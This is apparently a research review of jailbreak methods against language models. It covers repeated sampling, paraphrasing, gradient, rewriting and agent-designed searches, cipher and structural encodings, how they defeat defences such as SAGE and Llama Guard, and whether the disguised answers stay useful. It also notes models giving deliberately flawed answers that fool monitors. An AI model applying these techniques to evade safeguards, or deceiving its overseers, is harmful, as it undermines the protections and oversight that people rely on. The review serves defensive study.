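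Sampling 10,000 answers for every version of every request would take a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If the altered model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.1 and the original with probability 0.0001, each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a harmful answer. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so it is more useful to developers than to chatbot users.

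The researchers then asked Grok-3 for 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused four requests, which left 309. The paraphrases used no jailbreak technique, but they often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most effective paraphrase.

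To confirm the estimates, the researchers took 100 of the requests and, for each, sampled 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the paraphrase with the highest estimated risk. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the paraphrase on Llama 3.1 8B, from 17% to 64% on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 5% to 31% on Phi-4.

The comparison favours the paraphrases because the researchers had already identified the most effective of the 25. An ordinary attacker would not know which one to choose, but could still benefit by trying all of them. If the other 24 paraphrases of the Phi-4 request above never work, trying each of the 25 four times still gives a 57% chance of success, because four of the 100 tries use the effective one. Sending the original wording 100 times gives a chance of about 0.01%.

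Some of the paraphrases also changed the request slightly. One published example drops the second half of a two-part question, and another leaves out the user's statement that they want to trick a shop. Changes like these could make a model more willing to answer for reasons other than wording. Angell and colleagues describe the paraphrases as generally equivalent in meaning, and the published examples mostly support this.

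The number of paraphrases matters for the same reason as the number of tries. Let F(t) be the share of versions whose success rate is t or less. The chance that at least one of n randomly chosen versions has a rate above t is

1 − F(t)^n.

If one version in 50 has a rate above 10%, a random set of 25 versions has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a set of 100 has an 87% chance. Angell and colleagues used this formula to accurately predict the highest risk in a large group of paraphrased requests from their estimates for a smaller group.

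### Results on newer models

The models in these studies are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested something close to the original attack on two newer models. Each model received roughly 50,000 requests that a program had disguised with fixed text transformations. On Opus 4.8, 80 attempts (0.17%) succeeded, and on Fable 5, 17 (0.04%) did. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies did better on both.

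These rates are the share of attempts that succeeded, while Hughes and colleagues reported the share of requests that succeeded after many attempts. For a rough comparison, the formula at the start of this section implies that if every request had the average rate, 100 tries would succeed on about 16% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 4% of requests to Fable 5. Differences between requests would lower these figures. Both are far below the 41% that Hughes and colleagues found on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the requests and transformations were different.

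By the same calculation, an attacker who tried 10,000 versions of each request would succeed on 98% of requests to Fable 5, if every request had the same 0.04% success rate per try. The true figure would be much lower if the 17 successes came from a few easy requests, but we can't tell whether they did from the average rate per try.

Repeated attempts still make prompt injection much more likely to succeed, especially when a model operates a computer through its graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in this setting succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack never succeeded in 200 attempts. The benefit of more attempts therefore depends on the model's environment as well as the model.

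Not all developers publish these figures. A VentureBeat comparison of safety documents from 2026 found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results on Opus 4.8 for several different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. Google and Meta did not show how success grew with repeated attempts.

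## What do directed searches find that random variation does not?

A directed search uses the result of each try to choose the next one, whereas a best-of-N attacker learns nothing from a failed try. Using this feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries needed. For example, a combination lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion settings. If a display showed how many dials were correct after each attempt, someone could solve the dials one at a time and open the lock within 100 attempts.

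Attacks on language models differ in the feedback they use. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreaks, distinguishes searches that follow gradients, those that evolve a population of texts, and those in which a language model analyses failed attempts and writes better ones. In 2026, researchers had AI agents design the search itself.

### Gradients

Someone who has a model's weights can calculate a *gradient*, which estimates how a small change to each number in the input would change the probability of a chosen output. This works very well for images, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, adjusted images this way and got four models that accept images to produce toxic text in every test, with at most 500 adjustments per image. Text is harder to adjust because there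 is no token slightly different from "France". A search has to replace whole tokens, and the gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of each replacement.

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which became a standard method for text. It adds a string of tokens to the request, uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for those tokens, tests some of them and keeps the best. GCG searches for a string that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply with a fixed opening, such as "Sure, here is". Carlini and colleagues had found that a model that starts a harmful reply usually continues it, so the search can ignore the rest of the answer.

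GCG runs on a downloadable model and sends no queries to a chatbot while it searches, so the string it finds may not work on a closed model. GCG, an older attack, almost never worked on GPT-4o in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison.

### Rewriting and evolution

PAIR and TAP, two methods from 2023, need only the target's replies. In PAIR, one language model writes a version of the request, reads the target's reply and rewrites the request if the target refuses. TAP tries several rewrites at each step, and a judge model discards the least promising. *Adversarial Reframing* (Sakib, Kar and Das, 2026) cites fewer than twenty queries for PAIR, far below the thousands of tries in best-of-N experiments.

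Rewriting can also change the request. Sakib and colleagues propose a method in which a language model produces several rewrites and the program keeps the one with the best safety score, as long as its similarity in meaning stays within set limits. Their worked example starts with an openly harmful question. After five rewrites, it becomes a question about how the harm might happen by accident and how to prevent it. The safety score rises from 0.05 to 0.80, but a full answer to the last question would not answer the first.

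The same could happen to a harmless request. "What is the capital of France?" could become "Which French city has the most ministries?" and then "How do countries decide where to put their ministries?", which someone can answer without mentioning Paris. The search by Sakib and colleagues stops when the safety score is high enough, so a question that has become harmless can count as a success.

An evolutionary search scores a population of texts, discards the worst, and creates new ones by combining and altering the best. AutoDAN (2024) uses this method to produce readable text. It needs internal information from the model to score candidates, so it can't run directly on a closed chatbot. According to *SoK*, such searches can take many model evaluations, and their success may depend on the target's architecture.

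### Aiming at a meaning

GCG and AutoDAN both aim at one exact opening. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that this makes the search needlessly hard, because many different replies would satisfy the attacker. If q is the request, x the added text and y* the chosen reply, the older goal is to find the x that maximizes

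P(y* | q, x).

The Semantic Representation Attack (SRA) instead adds up the probabilities of all replies y in a set Y that share the wanted meaning:

the sum of P(y | q, x) over all y in Y.

The table uses invented figures to show the difference for three texts that someone might add to the France question.

| Added text | "The capital of France is Paris." | "It's Paris." | "Paris, on the Seine." | Total |
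|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 70% |
| B | 2% | 70% | 8% | 80% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Suppose a search accepts a text if the model gives the wanted reply at least half the time. A search for the first exact sentence accepts only A, while a search for the meaning also accepts B, which makes another wording the most likely, and C, which gives no single wording a probability of one half. The search for the meaning accepts every text the narrower search does, because the total probability of all the wordings is never smaller than the probability of one of them.

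The formal definition by Lian and colleagues also requires every reply in the set to exceed a minimum probability, which would rule out many of these extra solutions. Their program is less strict and stops as soon as it finds one reply with the right meaning.

The program builds the added text one token at a time. In the speed tests, it kept only tokens with a probability above 1/20 in their context. Probabilities add up to 1, so fewer than 20 tokens can qualify at each step. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this reduces the number of possible 40-token texts from about 10^180 to fewer than 20^40, or about 10^52. That is still far too many to try. In the main experiment, the search tried at most 25,000 candidates, and most successful attacks needed far fewer.

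### Success rates and transfer

Lian and colleagues compared SRA with earlier methods on 18 downloadable models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests on which each method succeeded, both for four of the models and on average across all 18.

| Model | Direct request | GCG | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 36.8% | 85.0% | 73.8% | 68.0% | 86.8% | 100% |
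| Llama 2 7B | 1.5% | 46.3% | 13.3% | 15.3% | 0.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 15.7% | 19.7% | 6.7% | 7.7% | 45.0% |
| R2D2 7B | 24.5% | 10.5% | 62.3% | 77.3% | 26.8% | 42.0% |
| Average of 18 | 43.4% | 69.8% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 71.6% | 89.4% |

SRA succeeded on an average of 89.41% of requests, but simply asking already succeeded on 43.36%. Many of the 18 models had weak safeguards, and SRA succeeded on fewer than half of the requests to the three most resistant models. No method was best against every model. R2D2, a model with specialized safety training, resisted GCG better than any other model in the comparison, but TAP succeeded on 77% of the requests to it.

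SRA's figures may also be somewhat too high. The search stops when a HarmBench classifier labels a reply as harmful. HarmBench normally uses the same kind of classifier to score the final results, so a mistaken label could both end the search and count as a success.

Aiming at a meaning seems to help most when an attacker takes a text found on one model and uses it on another. Lian and colleagues took requests from the AdvBench test set, searched on Vicuna 7B for 60 seconds per request, and tried the resulting texts on two other models.

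| Method | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered request | 5.4% | 1.9% | 21.2% |
| GCG | 73.7% | 5.2% | 24.8% |
| AutoDAN | 79.0% | 27.3% | 98.1% |
| SRA | 97.5% | 87.9% | 98.9% |

The strings from GCG worked little better on the other models than the unaltered requests did. They are also easy to detect because they look like gibberish. A filter that rejected highly improbable text stopped all the attacks that GCG produced against Vicuna 7B in a 60-second search, but it hardly affected SRA, which builds its text from likely tokens.

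Newer models resist the 2023 methods much better. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that PAIR succeeded on 41% of requests to GPT-4.1 and TAP on 43%, compared with 16% for direct requests. PAIR, TAP and transferred GCG strings never succeeded on GPT-5. An extended version of SRA, which searches on Vicuna 7B and then tries the results on the target, reached 47% on GPT-4.1 and 18.67% on GPT-5.

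The researchers attribute the lower rate on GPT-5 mainly to a separate content filter that blocked answers the model had begun to write. But according to the error message they reproduce, the prompt triggered the filter, so the filter may have blocked some requests before the model wrote anything.

### AI agents that design attacks

PAIR rewrites a request but always follows the same procedure. Several groups have since let AI agents change the procedure as well. *AgenticRed* (2026) uses a language model to design whole attack systems and treats each system's success rate as its fitness, as in an evolutionary search. In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent edits a program that contains the attack strategy. A fixed test scores the strategy with three judge models, and the agent reads the detailed results to work out why the score changed. The agent needs only ordinary access to the target model,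 and no model needs further training.

Each step of such a search takes a lot of compute, because the agent has to test a strategy on many requests to learn whether the change helped. But a good strategy is more reusable than a rewritten request, which usually serves only one purpose.

*Claudini* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that agents can improve on human designs. Its agents received more than 30 existing attack methods, their earlier results and a fixed amount of computation for testing new ones. Like GCG, the methods they invented need access to the target's weights. Against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a downloadable OpenAI model for classifying content, the new methods succeeded on up to 80% of forbidden requests that the agents had not used during development, compared with at most 50% for existing methods.

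Some methods that agents developed on three small models, using random target outputs, also worked for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist it. Transferring a method differs from transferring a GCG string, because the attacker still has to run the method on the new model and so needs its weights.

Agents can also carry out the attack in conversation. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hagendorff and colleagues in which reasoning models planned and conducted jailbreaks over several messages and almost always succeeded. Such an agent can use what it learned from one refusal to write its next message, without help from a human expert.

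### Repeating a structural encoding

An attacker can also improve on random variation without feedback, by choosing a more effective way to rewrite the request and repeating it. *Depth, Not Breadth*, a study from July 2026, compared the random character changes of Hughes and colleagues with a *structural encoding*, which presents the request as part of an unfinished computer program. The encoding produces the same text every time, so repeated tries differ only because the model samples its output at random.

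Each test used 100 forbidden requests, with 100 tries at each, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers. Without a defence, character noise and the encoding had similar success rates on two of the three main models. Character noise succeeded on 89% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B and 92% on Qwen2.5 7B, but 62% on Gemma 2 9B. The encoding succeeded on 95 to 97% of requests across the three models.

The researchers then added SAGE, a published defence that instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, both in the same reply. The last column counts behaviours for which at least one answer contained specific, usable detail.

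| Model | Character noise, 100 tries | Encoding, one try | Encoding, 100 tries | Behaviours with usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0% | 4.7% | 67% | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 1.8% | 22% | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 0.2% | 15% | 1 |

SAGE held up well against the noise and a single attempt with the encoding, but not against repeated attempts. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, repeated attempts still succeeded on 22% of behaviours, six of them with usable detail.

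The stricter counts matter because a model can fill in a program template without providing any real help. On Llama 3.1 8B, more than half of the answers the judge counted as successes contained only placeholders, restatements or other generic text. The Gemma result is also unstable: a second run found 8 successful behaviours instead of 15. The researchers also found an error in their encoding, and two corrected runs on Llama 3.1 8B gave 61% and 59% instead of 67%. That drop is small compared with the gap between the encoding and character noise on that model.

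### Which defence fails to what

The noise changes the text on every try and the encoding does not, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of encoding a request from the effect of varying its text. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore also tested plain requests repeated unchanged and paraphrases placed inside the encoding. The table shows how many of the 100 behaviours succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B with no defence, with SAGE, and with the guard classifier Llama Guard 3 checking the input.

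| Form of the request | Text on each try | No defence | SAGE | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Same | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Paraphrase | Different | 69 | not tested | 52 |
| Encoding | Same | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Paraphrase in the encoding | Different | 99 | 74 | 57 |

Encoding caused most of the failures of SAGE, the self-check. When the text stayed the same, encoding it raised the number of successful attacks from 7 to 67. Varying the encoded text added only seven more, which could be chance. Variation caused most of Llama Guard 3's failures, raising the number of successful attacks from 13 to 57 for encoded requests. Encoding the paraphrases made little difference, with 57 successes instead of 52. The study's title therefore fits the results for SAGE better than those for Llama Guard 3.

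An input classifier usually gives the same verdict on the same text. Of the 100 encoded requests, Llama Guard 3 blocked 86 on every try and let 10 through on every try. An attacker therefore gains little by resending a text, but gets a separate chance with each different text.

With SAGE, the model produces its assessment and its answer together, so each new try can also change the assessment. Removing the randomness from the model's output reduced successes against SAGE on Llama 3.1 8B from 59 to 16. Without a defence, it reduced them only from 96 to 83.

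Normalization would be useful here if it turned many variants into the same text, leaving the attacker fewer separate chances. The researchers standardized the characters, converted the text to lower case and collapsed repeated spaces. This merged none of the 100 random variants of each behaviour, because the scrambled letters were still out of order. On Llama 3.1 8B without a guard, it raised the attacker's success rate per try from 11.3% to 15.0%, presumably because the cleaner text was easier for the model to read.

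The most effective kind of variation also depends on the classifier. Character noise got at least one variant past Llama Guard 3 for 53 behaviours, while paraphrasing did so for 86. Against WildGuard with normalized text, noise succeeded for 93 behaviours and paraphrasing for 67. A developer who tests a guard with only one kind of variation could easily miss its main weakness.

### Chained transformations

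Bugnot and colleagues found that most simple combinations of techniques don't help attackers, although the results against SAGE might suggest combining as many as possible. They took 12 transformations, including translation, paraphrase, a cipher and a fictional setting, and applied all 132 ordered pairs to 520 forbidden requests. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model, without added defences.

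A pair counted as a success if both transformations were still recognizable in the final text and the pair worked better than either one alone. Depending on the model, only 5 to 14% of pairs met this standard, and no pair met it on all three.

Many transformations interfered with each other when combined. A language model carried out each step, and odd characters inserted in the first step usually disrupted the second, so the final text rarely showed both transformations. Other pairs seemed to help only because one transformation was already strong. A fictional setting alone succeeded on 47 to 70% of requests, while most other transformations stayed below 20%. Adding the fictional setting to a weak transformation worked better than the weak one alone, but usually worse than the fictional setting alone.

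Chance may explain some of the few successful pairs, because any improvement counted, however small. Bugnot and colleagues also calculated each pair's success rate only from requests in which both transformations had survived, but used all 520 requests for the single transformations. If the requests in which both survived were easier than average, a pair could look better than either transformation alone without being more effective.

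These findings are compatible with those of *Depth, Not Breadth*. Bugnot and colleagues applied two transformations in a fixed order and did not adapt them to the model's replies, while the other study repeated one encoding 100 times against a specific defence. Wei and colleagues, who succeeded against Claude v1.3, also combined techniques they had chosen to work together. An attacker gains more from finding the right combination than from adding transformations blindly.

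### What success and failure reveal

A successful directed search proves that a working version exists, but usually not that such versions are common. With the display, someone can open the ten-dial lock within 100 attempts even though only one setting in ten billion works. Random sampling gives a better estimate of how common working versions are. If 10 out of 10,000 random variants work, then probably around one in a thousand variants of that kind work.

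SRA is a partial exception, because its published algorithm makes little use of the target's refusals to guide its search. It extends the text with likely tokens and uses the replies mainly to decide when to stop. On 11 of the 18 models, it found a working text for every request within 25,000 candidates. If the classifier's labels are right, working texts were not extremely rare among the plausible ones it tried, at least on those older models.

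A failed search proves much less, as Carlini and colleagues showed. They used brute force on GPT-2 to find short token sequences that made the model produce an unlikely next token, so they knew that each task had a solution. Two leading search methods of the time solved 11.1% and 3.1% of these tasks, and only 30.6% and 9.5% even with ten times as many tokens to change. The failures therefore showed only that the search methods were weak.

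The better of these methods had also made Vicuna, a chatbot with safety training, produce toxic words in at most 8% of tests. GCG, which appeared in July 2023, succeeded on 85% of requests to Vicuna 7B in the later comparison. The 85% rate leaves little doubt that the model was vulnerable, though someone who had only the earlier results in June could have concluded that Vicuna was fairly robust. The two rates are not directly comparable because the tests used different tasks.

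A small change to a search can have a similar effect. When the 2026 version of SRA added one token at a time, it succeeded on 1.67% of requests to GPT-5. Adding up to four at a time raised the rate to 18.67%.

When every variant in a random sample fails, a larger sample gives stronger evidence, but only about the kind of variation sampled. If 10,000 random variants all fail, the success rate for such variants is probably below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, all 10,000 character-noise variants failed on Qwen2.5 7B with SAGE, but the structural encoding succeeded on 22 of the same 100 behaviours.

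## Does a disguised request still get a useful answer?

A version that gets past the safeguards helps an attacker only if the answer is usable. Suppose someone asks in code for the capital of France, and the model replies "Lyon" or just repeats the question. The model hasn't refused, but the person has gained nothing and may not notice that "Lyon" is wrong. If most disguises damaged answers this badly, only a small share of the possible versions would be dangerous. Researchers have measured the damage by scoring answers to forbidden requests and by putting harmless test questions through the same disguises.

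### Scoring answers to forbidden requests

Many early studies searched each answer for refusal phrases and counted everything else as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed their test to measure how much an answer would help the person asking. They chose 313 forbidden requests that someone with internet access could answer well within an hour, which makes the answers easier to check. A language model decides whether each answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the test calculates

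score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625.

Souly and colleagues compared several scoring methods with five people's ratings of 1,361 answers. On average, StrongREJECT's scores were 0.012 higher than the human ratings, while scores from a search for refusal phrases were 0.484 higher.

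The measured success rate of translated requests depends heavily on how the answers are scored. Yong and colleagues reported a 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic on GPT-4, but when Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce it, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated requests into four low-resource languages and sent them to three small downloadable models. The success rate was 96.0% when they scored answers by searching for refusal phrases and 2.7% when they used StrongREJECT's criteria. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

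Automated scoring has improved, but it still makes mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) found that StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% of answers in one dataset and 93.0% in another. JADES, a newer method that splits each request into smaller questions, agreed on 92.3% and 95.2%. The second dataset comes from *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which removed all the obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining answers. Only 73 of these (22%) were complete and relevant.

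A further weakness of such rubrics is that a convincing answer can be false. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but contains subtle errors that make it useless. These answers fooled every tested monitor that used only the model's output.

### Harmless questions in the same disguise

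Questions with a known answer avoid this problem. Researchers can ask a model the same harmless questions with and without a disguise, and calculate the loss as

(plain accuracy − disguised accuracy) / plain accuracy.

Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to 171 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and sent the results to GPT-4o. They also sent the 313 forbidden requests, disguised in the same ways, to Dolphin, a model retrained to remove its refusals. Neither model had much reason to refuse, so worse answers would reflect a loss of ability. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in other models tended to damage the answers most.

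Part of this pattern may come from the way they counted refusals. They searched for refusal phrases, so a disguise that made a model produce gibberish would seem good at preventing refusals. There were also exceptions, such as the rewriting attack PAIR, which was one of the two most effective jailbreaks by StrongREJECT score. An attacker who could pick the best of the 37 jailbreaks for each request would have averaged 0.95 out of 1 on GPT-4o.

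In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made Llama 3.1 models refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They measured accuracy only on the questions the model answered, so refusals did not count as wrong answers. One of these jailbreaks, PAIR, reduced accuracy on school maths problems by up to 92%. But adding an instruction to answer the questions restored the model's full accuracy, so the refusal instructions had not damaged its abilities. An attack that shows the model many examples of answered questions also reduced accuracy only slightly.

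PAIR's poor result in maths doesn't contradict its high StrongREJECT scores. Changing one number in a maths problem changes its answer, whereas an open question can keep its meaning after small changes. StrongREJECT also scores answers on how specific and convincing they are, without checking them against a known solution.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They used two disguises, each of which split the question into pieces within a longer text and also disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give about 25%. The model therefore lost about 85% of its advantage over guessing with the first disguise and about half with the second. The researchers did not find these losses very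 reassuring, because they thought the large difference between the two disguises meant that attackers could probably find others that reduced accuracy less.

### The loss in newer models

Later in 2026, another group at Anthropic (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*) tested 28 disguises on five Claude models. They took most of the disguises from outside experts who had attacked the company's safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 were ciphers, and the other nine used methods such as role play, planted instructions and strings added to the question. A program could apply each disguise from a fixed template.

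The multiple-choice test questions came from GPQA Diamond and four other sets: WMDP Bio (mostly factual recall), VCT (virology), ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) and CloningScenarios (multi-step DNA cloning problems). For each disguise, the researchers tried ten ways of prompting the model, such as telling it to decode the question first, and kept the best score. They did the same for the undisguised questions.

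The table shows accuracy without a disguise, then the average across all 28 disguises. The last row gives the average relative loss across the five sets. For the last column, the researchers set Opus 4.6 to reason as long as possible before answering.

| Questions | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64.6 → 39.1% | 70.2 → 51.4% | 74.2 → 56.6% | 83.3 → 68.5% | 85.9 → 70.9% | 92.4 → 87.3% |
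| WMDP Bio | 82.2 → 55.1% | 85.5 → 73.8% | 86.4 → 77.8% | 88.5 → 82.4% | 88.7 → 83.5% | 89.9 → 87.8% |
| VCT | 47.9 → 32.7% | 58.3 → 38.6% | 61.5 → 48.8% | 71.9 → 63.8% | 70.8 → 62.4% | 71.9 → 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA | 53.7 → 37.5% | 62.0 → 51.1% | 62.0 → 55.0% | 68.5 → 64.5% | 67.6 → 64.6% | 66.7 → 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios | 57.6 → 39.7% | 63.6 → 44.7% | 66.7 → 48.4% | 75.8 → 62.7% | 75.8 → 62.7% | 97.0 → 73.2% |
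| Average relative loss | 33% | 24% | 19% | 12% | 11% | 8% |

Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 20.4 percentage points, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.1. Two thirds of Opus's loss comes from CloningScenarios, and its average loss on the other four sets is 2.9 points. The CloningScenarios result is less certain because the undisguised scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, where one question changes the score by three points.

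In all five sets, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning did better on disguised questions than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain ones. An attacker who disguises a request to a new model may therefore get a better answer than an older model would give to the plain request.

Each model kept nearly all of its accuracy under some disguises and lost much more under others. The more capable models kept theirs under more disguises. An attacker with several working disguises can choose one that the model handles well, so the average overstates how much accuracy is lost in that case.

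### Which disguises cost the most

Ciphers generally reduce a model's performance more than other disguises do. Models from Sonnet 4 onwards lost less than 10% of their performance under most of the role-play and planted-instruction attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined closely. The more capable models also handled Base64, Morse code and letters swapped for similar-looking digits with almost no loss, but a few ciphers remained hard for every model, such as one that hides each character's number in a modified Fibonacci sequence.

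Much of the difference depends on whether a model can decode the question. In a sample of GPQA transcripts, decoding the question correctly correlated strongly with accuracy, and Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

Longer disguises also tended to make answers less useful. The number of tokens a disguise added had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the loss in usefulness, while the text's improbability under a language model had no clear relationship with it. For instance, writing each letter of the France question as an animal's name uses familiar words but makes the text much longer.

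Huang, Li and Tang (2024) had already found this dependence on difficulty in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, using codes they invented. Accuracy on MMLU fell steadily as the codes became harder, but it fell less for stronger models. Attacks on Claude, GPT-4o and Llama models worked best at medium difficulty, because models refused more requests in easy codes and gave poor answers in hard ones.

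The effect of splitting a question into pieces is harder to isolate. The two disguises tested on Claude Opus 4 also required disguised answers, so we can't attribute their large losses to the splitting alone. Answering in code may itself make reasoning harder. Zhu and colleagues cite research by Guo and colleagues in which models could translate a cipher accurately but struggled to reason in it.

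A plain paraphrase can leave the answer just as useful if it preserves every detail. For example, "Which city is the capital of France?" is no harder to answer than the usual wording. When details are lost, answers can get much worse, as they did with PAIR. Nikolić and colleagues found that answers from larger Llama models worsened about as much as those from smaller ones, which seems to contradict the trend in the Claude models. One explanation is that a better model can decode a harder cipher, but no model can recover a number that a rewrite has left out. Zhu and colleagues used templates that kept the original question recoverable, and did not test paraphrases written by a language model.

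Adding text around an unaltered question may barely reduce the usefulness of the answer. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack, puts a computer-generated string before the question to mislead the classifiers that protect the model. The attack reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by 2%. Strings that were better at misleading the classifier didn't make the answers any worse, so a defender can't assume that a more effective disguise will lead to a less useful answer.

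Disguising a request may reduce the usefulness of the answer more on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 biology research tasks to a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals, working as an agent that could search the web and delegate work. Nine disguises reduced its score by an average of 40%. The agent had at first decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which an outside monitor could have read, so the researchers told it to keep using the cipher throughout. It did so on only 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher, so the effect of fully disguised work on its score remains unknown.

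More capable models avoid most of the performance loss that many disguises cause in weaker models on short questions, but they avoid less of it on tasks that need long reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, where reasoning before answering helps most, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, where it helps least. Zhu and colleagues treat the link between the benefit of reasoning and the size of the loss as tentative because they had only five sets of questions.

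### Harmless questions as a stand-in

All these accuracy figures come from harmless questions, and a model may treat a forbidden request differently. *Strategic Dishonesty* describes errors in answers to harmful requests. A model that makes such errors could answer every disguised science question correctly and still give a useless answer to a forbidden request, so its accuracy on harmless questions would overstate what an attacker gains.

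The format of the questions can have the same effect. In Zhu and colleagues' two-step prompts, the model reasoned about the disguised question and then received the answer options in plain text. The options can reveal what the question was about, and a model that has understood only part of the question can still choose the most plausible option. Someone making a forbidden request usually has no list of options and needs a complete answer.

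Tests on subjects with easily checked answers, such as maths, could also overstate how much disguises damage answers to real malicious requests. *JailMeter* argues that these subjects may not represent such requests. Some malicious requests need only a well-known fact, and the results on WMDP Bio suggest that disguises damage recall less than reasoning.

Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreaks on questions that have known answers but that a model usually refuses. They rewrote maths problems to be about bombs and other dangerous subjects, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's safety training made it refuse most of them. For comparison, they also rewrote the problems to be about unicorns and other harmless but equally odd subjects. Jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26% compared with the harmless versions. However, solving these problems still requires no dangerous knowledge.

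A developer can also compare a model's answers to forbidden requests with those of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of required details for each forbidden question. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained at least half as many of these details as an answer from a model without safeguards. This measures how much usefulness is lost on the forbidden requests themselves, although the language models that check the details can still accept a convincing error as correct.

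## Do the many versions share a few patterns?

The France question has 16,777,216 capitalizations, but one rule generates all of them, and converting the text to lower case removes the differences. If most jailbreaks also come from a few methods, a developer could defend against those methods, and the number of texts would matter less. Defense would be easier still if different versions of a request produced similar activations inside the model, because a safeguard could then act on the features those activations share.

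### Lists of techniques

Researchers have sorted jailbreaks in several ways, and the number of categories depends on the purpose. Wei and colleagues needed only two, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, to explain why safety training fails. Dhahbi and Thimmaraju wanted to find out which safeguard fails. They assumed that a chatbot service checks both inputs and outputs, and that it checks each for particular words and for intent. This gives four checkpoints, and they designed 13 techniques that each target one of them.

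In 3,312 tests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each answer was weighted by how much harmful information it leaked. Techniques aimed at input word checks scored 13%, while those aimed at output checks scored 72 to 79%. Sorting techniques by the check they target can therefore help a developer find weak points. But the companies don't publish exactly how their safeguards work, so outsiders can't confirm that these four checkpoints exist.

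*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea of a limited repertoire more directly, by learning a dictionary of jailbreak skills from earlier attacks and checking whether later attacks recombine them. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that later attacks mostly do. If so, there may be few enough combinations to cover in training. Thirty skills, for example, form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and a program could generate training examples for all of them. Bugnot and colleagues also found that transformations often interfere with each other, so many combinations would not help an attacker.

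However, a dictionary can describe new attacks without helping anyone predict them, just as the alphabet can spell every English sentence written next year but can't be used to predict those sentences. Broad categories have the same weakness. Mismatched generalization, which Wei and colleagues described in 2023, covers the past-tense attack that Andriushchenko and Flammarion published in 2024, but the category didn't indicate that the past tense in particular would work. A dictionary is stronger evidence for a small number of patterns if its entries are specific enough to build a defence on and later attacks rarely require new entries.

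### Refusal directions

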